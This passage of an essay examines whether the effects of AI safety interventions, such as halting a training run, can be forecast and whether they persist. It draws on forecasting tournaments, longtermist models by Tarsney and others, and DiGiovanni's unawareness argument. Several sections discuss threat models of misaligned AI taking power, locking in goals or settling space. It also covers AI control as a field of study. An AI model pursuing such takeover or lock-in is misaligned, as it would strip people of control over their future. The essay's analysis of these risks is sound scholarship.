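| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% when a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% when it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Specialists on borders did no better than the others, although both groups beat the base rate. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

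This is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead. However, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the period was fairly calm. Only 15 specialists on nuclear weapons took part across both years. They also had to answer quickly, at about one country per minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

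The researchers also checked how much the results depended on luck. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use one in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use past scores to choose whom to trust about catastrophes.

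### Forecasting AI progress

AI has changed much faster than national borders, and forecasters have often underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

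Four questions concerned AI results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given the progress that occurred a 24.6% probability, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% probability, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

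Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions against reading too much into the gold medal. The AI systems solved five of the six problems, but those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. With a different set of problems, the systems might have missed gold. The forecasters were wrong about the medal, but partly because of bad luck.

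The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did better with forecasts he published in mid-2022 for two of the same tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. The results a year later fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, both close to the middle.

Forecasters in the institute's tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, but overestimated growth in AI computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

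AI models' test scores affect the world only through what people do with the models, so someone planning an intervention could predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about how companies, governments or markets will respond.

In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. The managers therefore have reason to start from a trend when they predict AI capabilities, though this is less helpful for predicting the effects of an intervention meant to break the trend.

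The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term predictions to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post on the tournament, suggests that the tournament's long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. This may go too far, since an informed opinion can still be evidence, but there is no track record yet for judging how reliable these opinions are.

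### Why an effect is harder to forecast than an event

The managers need to forecast the probability of catastrophe if they halt and the probability if they don't. The difference is the predicted effect of the halt. Only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.

Suppose Ann thinks the risk of catastrophe is 8% if the company halts and 12% if it doesn't, so she expects a halt to help. Ben thinks the risk is 8% with a halt and 5% without one, so he expects it to do harm. If the company halts and no catastrophe follows, both get a Brier score of 0.08² = 0.0064. Their scores would also be equal if a catastrophe did follow, so no result after a halt could show which of them was right about whether it raised or lowered the risk.

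Even the forecast that can be scored concerns a single event. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5%, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. We can use scores to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are sensible across many events, but not whether a particular probability was right.

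Comparing companies that halted with companies that didn't can also mislead, because companies are more likely to halt when they see danger. Suppose that half of new models are dangerous, and that companies halt for 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Suppose also that a halt lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% for a dangerous model, and from 2% to 1% for a safe one. Catastrophe would then follow about 18% of halts but only 7% of decisions to continue. Halting would look harmful even though it lowered the risk for both kinds of model. A forecaster who predicted both percentages correctly, but took the difference between them as the effect of halting, would wrongly advise companies to continue.

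Forecasters can partly get around these problems by splitting a prediction into steps. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both think there is an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the weapons if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. Asking about each step reveals that they disagree sharply about both, and later events can show which step each of them got wrong.

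The managers could do the same with the early effects of a halt. They could ask forecasters how likely a rival is to release a stronger model within six months if the company halts, and how many serious security flaws its staff would fix in that time. If the company halts, the managers can check both answers after six months. They still couldn't score forecasts of what would have happened if the company had continued, or check whether the early effects make catastrophe less likely.

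### How far successful predictions have reached

The five cases offer some evidence that the effects of interventions can be predicted, but most of the successful predictions were fairly easy. Geneticists stopped when Berg's group asked them to, the virology pause ended in a new policy, and human feedback made models follow instructions better. In the last two cases, the US government controlled its own funding and policy, and OpenAI controlled its own models. The 2023 letter's signers had no such control over the AI companies, which ignored them. Berg's group succeeded without such control, but it was asking a small community to stop for a short time.

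The larger effects of these interventions came later and depended on people the planners didn't control. Some of them may have been good. Asilomar may have made biotechnology safer as well as helping it grow, and the boom that followed ChatGPT may turn out to have given the world a useful early warning. The people who began these interventions mostly had no way to know whether the later effects would be good or bad, and in Asilomar's case this is still unclear decades later.

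A correct prediction of a later effect doesn't show that the effect was predictable, because when enough people make predictions, some will be right by chance. The managers would need to know in advance which forecasters to believe, and the tournament produced no evidence that they could use short-term accuracy to decide this for the risks that matter most.

Even if all five interventions had clearly turned out well, they would be weak evidence about the next one. If 45% of such interventions did serious harm, independently of one another, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the five did.

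## Whether effects last or wash out

The moratorium on recombinant DNA is only about fifty years old, while the largest estimates in the case for putting the long run first depend on effects that last for thousands or millions of years. Most changes don't last that long. Governments repeal laws, companies drop promises, and other researchers discover what a careful one withheld. An act changes the distant future only if something preserves the change, or if the change affects which of several lasting states the world ends up in.

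Suppose an intervention's effect has a fixed probability *r* of being cancelled each year. The effect then lasts 1/*r* years on average, which is 100 years if *r* is 1% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. The probability that it survives for *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 1% a year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

An intervention's effect washes out when the world ends up as it would have been without the intervention. This can happen because the gain is lost, as when legislators repeal a safety law, or because it would have come later anyway, as when legislators would have passed the same law ten years later. If each has a 1% chance of happening per year, the effect lasts about 50 years on average, though the law itself may stay in force much longer.

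### Tarsney's model

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether this kind of decay defeats the case for prioritizing the long run. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health programs, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, a benefit he treats as one unit of value. The other is research to reduce the risk of extinction, for which he counts only the benefits more than 1,000 years from now.

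Tarsney calls the events that cancel the research's effect "exogenous nullifying events". One example is a later catastrophe. If humanity dies out in the year 5000, its earlier survival makes no difference after that date. Another is the arrival of a new civilization. If a new intelligent species evolved on Earth, or settlers came from elsewhere in the universe, there would be a civilization here even if humans had died out. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*.

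In the simpler version of his model, humanity never leaves Earth, and the research has an expected value of

*p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *p* is how much the research raises the probability that civilization survives the next 1,000 years, and *v* is the value of a civilization for one year. The term e^(−*rt*) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the effect by year *t*, and *T* is the last year in which Earth is habitable, 500 million years from now. Unless *r* is extremely small, the expression is close to *pv*/*r*.

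Tarsney chooses figures unfavorable to the research. He supposes that humanity would raise its probability of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. A million dollars pays for 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work that this would involve, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at 600,000 units a year, which is six billion years of healthy life. Each year the effect lasts is then worth 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units, and the research matches the health programs only if the effect lasts about 83 million years on average. Even if nothing ever cancelled the effect, the research would be worth only six times as much as the health programs.

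In the other version, people begin to settle the stars in the year 3022. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million of them. The value of civilization then rises with the number of stars they have reached, which grows with the cube of time because the settled region is a sphere. This makes *r* far more important. The integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, so once most of the value comes from other stars, dividing *r* by ten multiplies the value of the research by about 10,000. (The increase slows for a while when the settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser beyond it.) Tarsney's results, in units where the health programs are worth 1, include these:

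| Yearly rate *r* | Average duration | Earth only | Settling the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people settle other star systems, the research is the better option when *r* is below about 0.0135% a year, which means its effects last more than about 7,400 years on average. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower, but he can't rule out a higher one.

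The Earth-only result also depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and if future civilization on Earth were worth 100 times as much per year as today's, the research would be the better choice whenever *r* was below about 0.6% a year. An effect would then need to last only about 170 years on average.

### Tiny chances of enormous futures

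Tarsney argues that using a single best guess for each quantity in the model is a mistake, because all of them are very uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate *r* is at most one in a million. The chance of both is one in a million. The research is worth 47 million units if both are true, so this possibility alone adds 47 units to its expected value, and the research easily beats the health programs.

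Tarsney also considers a more extreme future in which people surround stars with computers that run 10²⁵ happy digital minds per star. Assigning tiny probabilities to this future and to faster travel raises the expected value of the research to at least 160 billion units. Nearly all of that value comes from possibilities with a combined probability of about one in a trillion, and the research has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference in the first place.

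Tarsney is uneasy about letting minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs decide everything. Many people think this is unreasonable, though there is no agreed rule for when to ignore such chances. The probabilities are also matters of judgment. A reviewer of his paper thought that the scenarios with digital minds and the fastest space travel might deserve probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney finds that overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't plainly refute it.

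This worry is much weaker for the largest AI safety interventions than for a single research grant, which is much closer to Tarsney's example. If a worldwide halt lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, its *p* would be 500 billion times his. The halt would cost far more than the $1 million in his example, but the case for it would not depend on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

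### A billion years of things going wrong

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks effects a billion or more years away should not influence anyone's decisions. One of his arguments, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, is that the probability of a lasting effect shrinks quickly over time. A donation today can make a difference in a billion years only if an unbroken chain of events connects it to that difference. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000.

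He also tries much more favorable assumptions, with a 1% chance that people who survive the next 10,000 years will nearly eliminate the risk of extinction and lock in good values. The chain would then have a 1% chance of breaking in each million-year period. Even so, it would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand such periods. Multiplying by the initial 1% gives about 4 chances in ten million, before counting the small chance that the donation mattered at all.

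In an earlier blog post, Schwitzgebel argued more simply that humanity can't survive a million years if the risk of extinction is 1% per century. Richard Yetter Chappell quotes this in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) and finds it unpersuasive. Elsewhere, Chappell has complained that critics such as Schwitzgebel don't allow enough for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

Over long periods, nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that the rate of risk is very low, so it is a mistake to average the possible rates first and then compound the result. For example, if the risk is certainly 1% per century, the chance of surviving a million years is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If there is instead a 99% chance that the risk is 1% per century and a 1% chance that it is one in a million per century, the average risk is almost the same, but the chance of surviving a million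 years is about 1%.

This is a good reply to the shrinking probabilities, although it again makes the case depend on possibilities that may be unlikely. It doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's other main argument, about whether long-run effects are good or bad. In his example, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but if people survive, it frightens them into being more careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would then be 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

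Schwitzgebel doesn't want a nuclear war. He thinks such stories are easy to invent, and that nobody has a good way to tell which of them are true over a billion years. (He adds that if the universe lasts forever, every act may have infinitely many good and bad effects, so that their sum is undefined. That is a problem for anyone who adds up value over all time, whatever they can predict.)

He is more hopeful about shorter periods. He accepts that a nuclear war would probably be bad over the next thousand years, and he supports work on AI risk for the sake of people living in the next few centuries. So his argument removes the largest estimated benefits from the case for AI safety interventions, but much of that case remains.

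### How common lasting effects are

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that many present choices have long-run effects large enough to outweigh their short-run ones. He argues that for most acts, larger long-run effects are less likely, and their probability falls faster than their size grows. In his example, an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The act then has less than a one in a million chance of saving more than fifty lives, and its chance of saving a billion is far too small to matter.

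Thorstad doesn't claim that a bell curve fits every act. It would poorly fit efforts to prevent extinction, which may have a small chance of an enormous effect and little chance of anything between that and no effect. Even when an act might have large, lasting effects, he worries that the possible good and bad effects may cancel out in expectation. He also calls this "washing out," although the effects themselves may never fade.

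Thorstad makes an exception for asteroids. Since the 1990s an American survey has spent $70 million finding about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact this century would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10¹³ people would otherwise live in the future. He concludes that the survey cost at most about $7 for each expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars for the best health charities.

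His stated figures give a cost of about $42,000, because the $7 leaves out the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact this century. On his lowest population estimate, the survey therefore does worse than the charities. With 10¹⁶ future lives, the cost falls to about $42 and the survey does much better, if people could act on a warning.

In a talk on the paper, Thorstad granted that his exception probably covers philanthropists willing to give to any cause. This may be a bigger concession than he intends. Anyone with money to give could spend it on finding asteroids or something similar, so many decisions include at least one option with effects that could last.

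### Why AI might be an exception

Friederich says his doubts don't apply if people alive now can determine the values of the distant future. Some researchers think AI will make this possible through what they call lock-in. Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. AI might cause lock-in by killing everyone, or by making some institution or set of values extremely durable.

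It is easier to predict whether extinction would last, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that a replacement civilization would arrive less than once in a million years. Survival is less durable. If a halt prevents a catastrophe in 2030 and something else kills everyone in 2130, the halt has extended human survival by only a century. Its value therefore depends on how safe later centuries are.

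Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy. An intelligent civilization would then still exist, and the size of the loss would depend on whether anything about that civilization was good.

The claim about institutions and values is more speculative. Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, later made a fuller case.

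Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that human institutions change because leaders die, their successors want different things, and later generations reinterpret what the founders wrote. An institution run by advanced AI could avoid all three. It could store many digital copies of its goals and routinely correct errors in them. If a dispute arose about what the goals meant, it could consult a stored copy of the original AI system. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

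The claim about storage is the strongest part of this argument. Engineers already copy data with almost no errors, and nothing in physics seems to prevent them from doing so for a very long time. But an exact copy of a goal is useless unless the AI system acts on it as intended, including in situations nobody foresaw, and developers can't yet ensure that it will. Locking in goals that people have deliberately chosen would therefore require solving much of the alignment problem, though goals that nobody chose might be locked in without solving it.

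It is harder to see how one institution would become powerful enough. While several powers compete, each has to keep adapting to the others or risk losing. Someone would have to win outright or bring about an agreement much broader than any that exists now. An advanced AI system might give its owner a large enough lead to do this, but there is little evidence for that prediction.

Schwitzgebel adds that a very rigid system might not survive problems its designers hadn't imagined. He also doubts that people could bind creative and intelligent descendants to today's values forever.

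Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could lock in, but they doubt that concern for the distant future would be among them. They argue that people are partial to themselves and those close to them, and will probably stay that way without some moral improvement. They also argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects tend to be bad. If they are right, a lock-in is more likely to preserve something harmful, which would be a reason to prevent one rather than try to steer it.

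Even someone who finds all these doubts convincing may still need to consider lock-in. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives last for another century, and a 5% chance that they last for a million years. Their expected duration is then about 50,000 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Tarsney thinks that changes to institutions and values are generally easier to undo than extinction, and easier to make later if an early attempt fails, so he expects efforts to prevent extinction to have more lasting effects. Lock-in by AI would be an exception, if it is possible.

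### How long laws last

Most people who campaign for AI laws need to know how long ordinary policies last, because they aren't counting on an institution that lasts a million years. Looking only at which old laws are still in force can overstate the lasting effect of passing them, since the popular ones might have passed later anyway.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found a way around this problem in a study that Cowen (2023) publicized in *Persistence in policy*. He traced the history of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, except that only the first becomes law. Any difference between the two groups decades later is therefore probably an effect of the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

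Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. The effect is presumably close to 100 points on the day after the vote. If it falls to 40 points over a century at a constant rate, it shrinks by about 0.9% a year and lasts roughly 110 years on average. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and in referendums in other countries.

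These effects are remarkably durable for politics. But if they kept fading at the same rate, only about 0.01% of the effect would remain after 1,000 years. That is far too little for the numbers in Tarsney's model, unless something else takes over from the law and preserves its effect.

AI laws may also be less persistent than the average policy in the study. Freitas-Groff found less persistence for referendums that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage beforehand. AI affects nearly everyone and is constantly in the news. He estimated that persistence after a century was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because popular policies tend to pass eventually even if they fail at first. In Congress, failed proposals often came back in a weaker form.

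A law can also remain in force after it no longer has any effect. A limit on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would still count as in force even if developers could build dangerous models with far less computation.

### What a delay has to change

If AI training halts for six months and the world then goes through the same events half a year late, ending up in the same lasting state, the halt will have made almost no difference to the year 3000. It will have postponed the benefits of AI, and some people who might have lived will have died, but these losses don't grow with the length of the future. If a good future would last a million years at a steady level, losing six months of it is as bad as lowering the probability of reaching it by one in two million.

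A halt has large long-run effects only if it changes how likely different lasting states are. It might do so by giving researchers time to solve a problem that would otherwise have led to extinction, or by changing which company or country is ahead when someone builds a system powerful enough to make that lead permanent.

This makes the persistence problem easier in one respect, because the halt's effect on the field only has to last until the world enters a lasting state, which then preserves it. Suppose something has a 5% chance each year of cancelling the halt's effect on how careful developers are. The effect then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a hundred. People who expect AI to cause extinction or lock-in within a decade or two therefore have less reason to worry about washing out than people who expect it in the next century. A law would probably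 last long enough for them, since the effects Freitas-Groff found were still above 40 points after twenty years.

The effects of one company's halt may not last even that long. The direct effect on timing can disappear as soon as a rival catches up, and the promises that go with a halt can be short-lived too. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years. A lasting effect would be more likely if the halt led to a law or treaty, or if the company's staff used the time to make a discovery that would not be forgotten. Even then, the discovery would make a difference only until someone else would have made it.

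An intervention's harms can also last as long as its benefits. In Tarsney's model, *p* is the difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative. The research would then do as much expected harm as the good the table shows for a positive *p* of the same size. Tarsney mostly leaves this possibility aside because he assumes that critics of long-run interventions doubt the benefits more than they fear harmful side effects. That may be fair for asteroid surveys, but it isn't true of the debate about pausing AI. If a halt put a careless developer in the lead, and that developer then caused extinction or locked in a bad regime, the harm would last as long as the benefit of a successful halt.

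The value of a lasting state may also change over time. Tarsney points out that civilization might survive for millions of years but drift between good and terrible institutions, so that its survival would be worth little on average. He doubts that the good and bad periods would balance almost exactly. But even if they don't, it could still be unclear whether survival is good or bad overall, because the bad periods could outweigh the good ones.

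## Outcomes nobody has thought of

Tarsney's model gives future civilization a single value per year, *v*. The managers would need a similar value for every lasting state that their halt might make more or less likely. But they can picture these states too coarsely to say how good or bad each would be, and some of the outcomes that matter may not have occurred to anyone. Philosophers call both forms of this problem unawareness.

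Someone who has never heard of the alignment problem is unaware in the first way. They might want companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible so that it can prevent pandemics and nuclear wars, and they couldn't work out from their own reasoning what they had missed. By contrast, many people have thought about misaligned AI taking over, but that phrase covers a wide range of futures. The AI systems might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or they might leave humans 1% of it. People can't judge how bad a takeover would be without specifying which of these futures they mean.

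### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

Someone can be very uncertain and still know exactly what they are trading off. Suppose that in one possible world act A saves one more life than act B, that in another B saves two more than A, and that the first world is three times as likely. A's expected advantage is then

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 lives.

Nobody knows which world is the real one, but each has a definite value, so the sum makes sense.

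With unawareness, a person lacks values for some outcomes. They could assign a number to "misaligned AI takes over" by guessing the average value of all the futures it covers. But they can't get this number from their moral values alone, because they haven't described those futures. They would also need a number for the catch-all, which is everything nobody has thought of.

Anthony DiGiovanni wrote four posts on this problem for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. In the third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that any single number for an act's expected value would be arbitrary, so the expected value should be an interval.

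### An interval instead of a number

His model uses a set of probabilities (also called imprecise probability), meaning that a person holds several probability assignments at once because the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose that a takeover could end only with the paperclips or with humans keeping 1%. In DiGiovanni's example, one assignment in the set makes the paperclips 80% likely and the other ending 20% likely, and another reverses the figures. If the paperclips are worth 0 and the other ending 1 (invented values), a takeover has an expected value of 0.2 on the first assignment and 0.8 on the second. If the set includes every assignment in between, the expected value is the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

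He means that the evidence and sound principles of reasoning don't support any answer narrower than the interval, not that the true expected value is somewhere inside it and more thought would find it.

An interval can still be precise enough for a comparison. Most people know the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the exact height of either. DiGiovanni holds that one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Philosophers disagree about how to choose when neither act passes this test.

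Suppose that, depending on the assignment, halting is anywhere from one unit worse to two units better than carrying on. The two options are then incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, any small bonus to one would make it better than the other. But if the managers learn that halting would bring a certain extra benefit of 0.1 units, the range only moves to between −0.9 and 2.1, and the options are still incomparable.

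### Three premises

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, so that critics could say exactly which step they reject. The argument is about impartial comparisons, which count the effects on everyone, however distant in space or time. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Normative: to be justified in preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you must expect that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
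2. Conceptual: if you understand the consequences coarsely enough, you have no grounds to expect that your idealized self would rate A above B, below it or level with it.
3. Empirical: everyone's understanding of every pair of acts is that coarse, because of unawareness if nothing else.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

The normative premise doesn't require you to know what your idealized self would conclude, or to calculate anything. If you had exactly as much reason to think that self would value an act at *x* as at −*x*, for every *x*, you could expect a value of zero and compare the act with others on that basis. The conceptual premise rules out avoiding the conclusion by giving each act a precise expected value, or by doing without numbers but always going with a best guess about which act is better.

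The argument doesn't imply that AI safety interventions do harm, or that all acts are equally good. It applies equally to doing nothing, so it gives the managers no reason to continue the training run. It also depends on what people know now. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that people could compare some acts if they had far more evidence and better theories, though he expects this to be very hard.

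Other moral reasons remain, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion. The managers might halt because they promised their staff they would, or because they think it wrong to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But if the argument is right, they can't justify a halt by saying it makes the future as a whole better.

One reader tested this with an extreme choice between torturing his own family and friends and giving $100 to a charity that helps shrimp. DiGiovanni agreed that it is indeterminate which would do more for total welfare, but added that conscience and other moral views still forbid the torture. Many people will conclude from the first half of that answer that a premise must be false. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which act has the better total consequences, because a judgment about the total is only as good as the judgments about the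 individual consequences, and there are too many of those for intuition to handle.

### A worked case

To show how this could affect an AI safety intervention, DiGiovanni imagines someone who wants to increase welfare everywhere and is considering working on AI control. AI control is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned.

The person first assumes that it would be good to stop AI from taking power from humans, then wonders which humans would have that power instead. Some people's values are frightening, and people might be worse than an AI system at cooperating or at thinking carefully about what to do with the universe. The person also wonders whether their work would reduce the risk of a takeover. The work might speed up AI capabilities, make companies complacent, or attract people who would otherwise have done something more useful. It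 might intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons. If such a war kept people from ever settling space, alien civilizations might settle it instead, and the person has no idea whether that would be better or worse.

DiGiovanni divides these doubts into two kinds, using a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. Some are about whether the work's intended result would be good. The others are about whether the work would achieve that result without doing more damage elsewhere.

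He then puts numbers on the story. In his model, the future soon locks into one of four states, and the work matters only because it changes their probabilities. He gives these ranges:

| State | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AI systems that have taken power from humans settle space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
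| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans settle space | whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the work is the change in each state's probability multiplied by that state's value, added up over the four states. DiGiovanni works through three pairs of cases, all within these ranges:

| Case | Rogue | Benevolent | Malevolent | Other | Net effect |
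|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 2.0 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020 × 0.7 | 0.010 × 0.2 | 0.001 × −0.2 | 0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0020 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 3b | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

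In the first pair of cases, the work makes a rogue future two percentage points less likely, and the cases differ only in how good a benevolent human future would be. The work does good only if a benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as a rogue one, because only half of the two points go to the benevolent future and nearly all the rest go to "other", which is worth nothing here.

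In the second pair, the work either lowers or raises the probability of a rogue future by half a point. In the third, it lowers that probability by the same small amount in both cases, but in 3b most of the probability goes to "other" instead of to the benevolent state.

Many people would reject the idea that a future run by rogue AI could be worth anything. Someone who assigns zero value to every state except the benevolent one can ignore most of the table. For them, whether the work does good or harm depends only on whether it makes the benevolent state more likely. DiGiovanni's range for that effect runs from half a point less likely to a full point more likely, so the work could do either. Managers who care only about people alive today would face the same doubt.

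He admits he made up the numbers and says this is the point, because nobody has good reason to narrow the ranges. But the table only shows what follows from ranges this wide. Someone who thinks AI control almost certainly lowers the risk of a takeover, and that a takeover would be far worse than the alternatives, would use narrower ranges and might find that the work does good in every case.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons for keeping the ranges wide. First, the possibilities people have thought of may not be typical of those they haven't. People who like to act may mostly think of reasons to act, and everyone's ideas depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. Second, dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain futures where the work helps and futures where it does harm.

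### Whether a single number is arbitrary

Greaves and MacAskill reject the conceptual premise, because they think unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty. People who lack information may choose differently than they would with it, and so may people who have failed to think of some possibilities, but in both cases the choice can still be rational given what they had to go on. DiGiovanni replies that unaware people, unlike uncertain ones, can't say precisely which outcomes they are weighing against one another, so their values don't yield a precise number.

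He seems right that the number would have to come from somewhere else, and sometimes it can come from past records. An actuary can put a price on "all other losses" because insurers keep records of past losses, including strange ones, but there are no such records for superintelligence.

Another objection is that people who refuse to give a number are only uncomfortable committing to one. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this objection to Greaves and to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and replies that choosing a number isn't just difficult, because the person has no reason to choose it over many others.

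The ends of an interval are arbitrary too, as DiGiovanni concedes. He calls his model the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind, and thinks it would be odd to respond to the arbitrariness by making an even more arbitrary guess. But the arbitrariness may be a bigger problem than he allows. If the advantage of halting runs from −0.1 to 5, halting and carrying on are incomparable, but if it runs from 0.1 to 5, halting is better. Nobody can justify an exact endpoint, yet a small shift in one would then determine whether the managers have an impartial reason to halt. To avoid this, he needs the intervals to be so wide that no reasonable choice of endpoints would change the verdict.

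### Whether guesses beat chance

Someone can give up on precise numbers and still trust their best guess. People can predict the answers to hard geopolitical questions better than chance, often without much analysis. Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that similar thinking should make people's guesses about which acts do more good at least better than nothing.

If the managers gain one unit for a correct guess and lose one for a wrong guess, and they are right 51% of the time, following the guess has an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 units, so even a tiny edge seems to be enough to act on.

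DiGiovanni replies that nobody knows they have the edge. Success at near-term forecasting is some evidence of it. But intuitions about the far future may be shaped by something other than the truth, such as which ideas people find interesting, and explicit models of the consequences support conflicting conclusions. If the probability of guessing correctly could reasonably be anything from 45% to 60%, the expected value of following the guess ranges from −0.1 to +0.2. He claims only that it is unclear how much weight to give intuition, not that intuition is usually wrong.

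The forecasting evidence supports him to some extent. The successful long-range forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons were about how governments behave, which people have studied for centuries. Forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far not helped identify whose guesses about catastrophe to trust.

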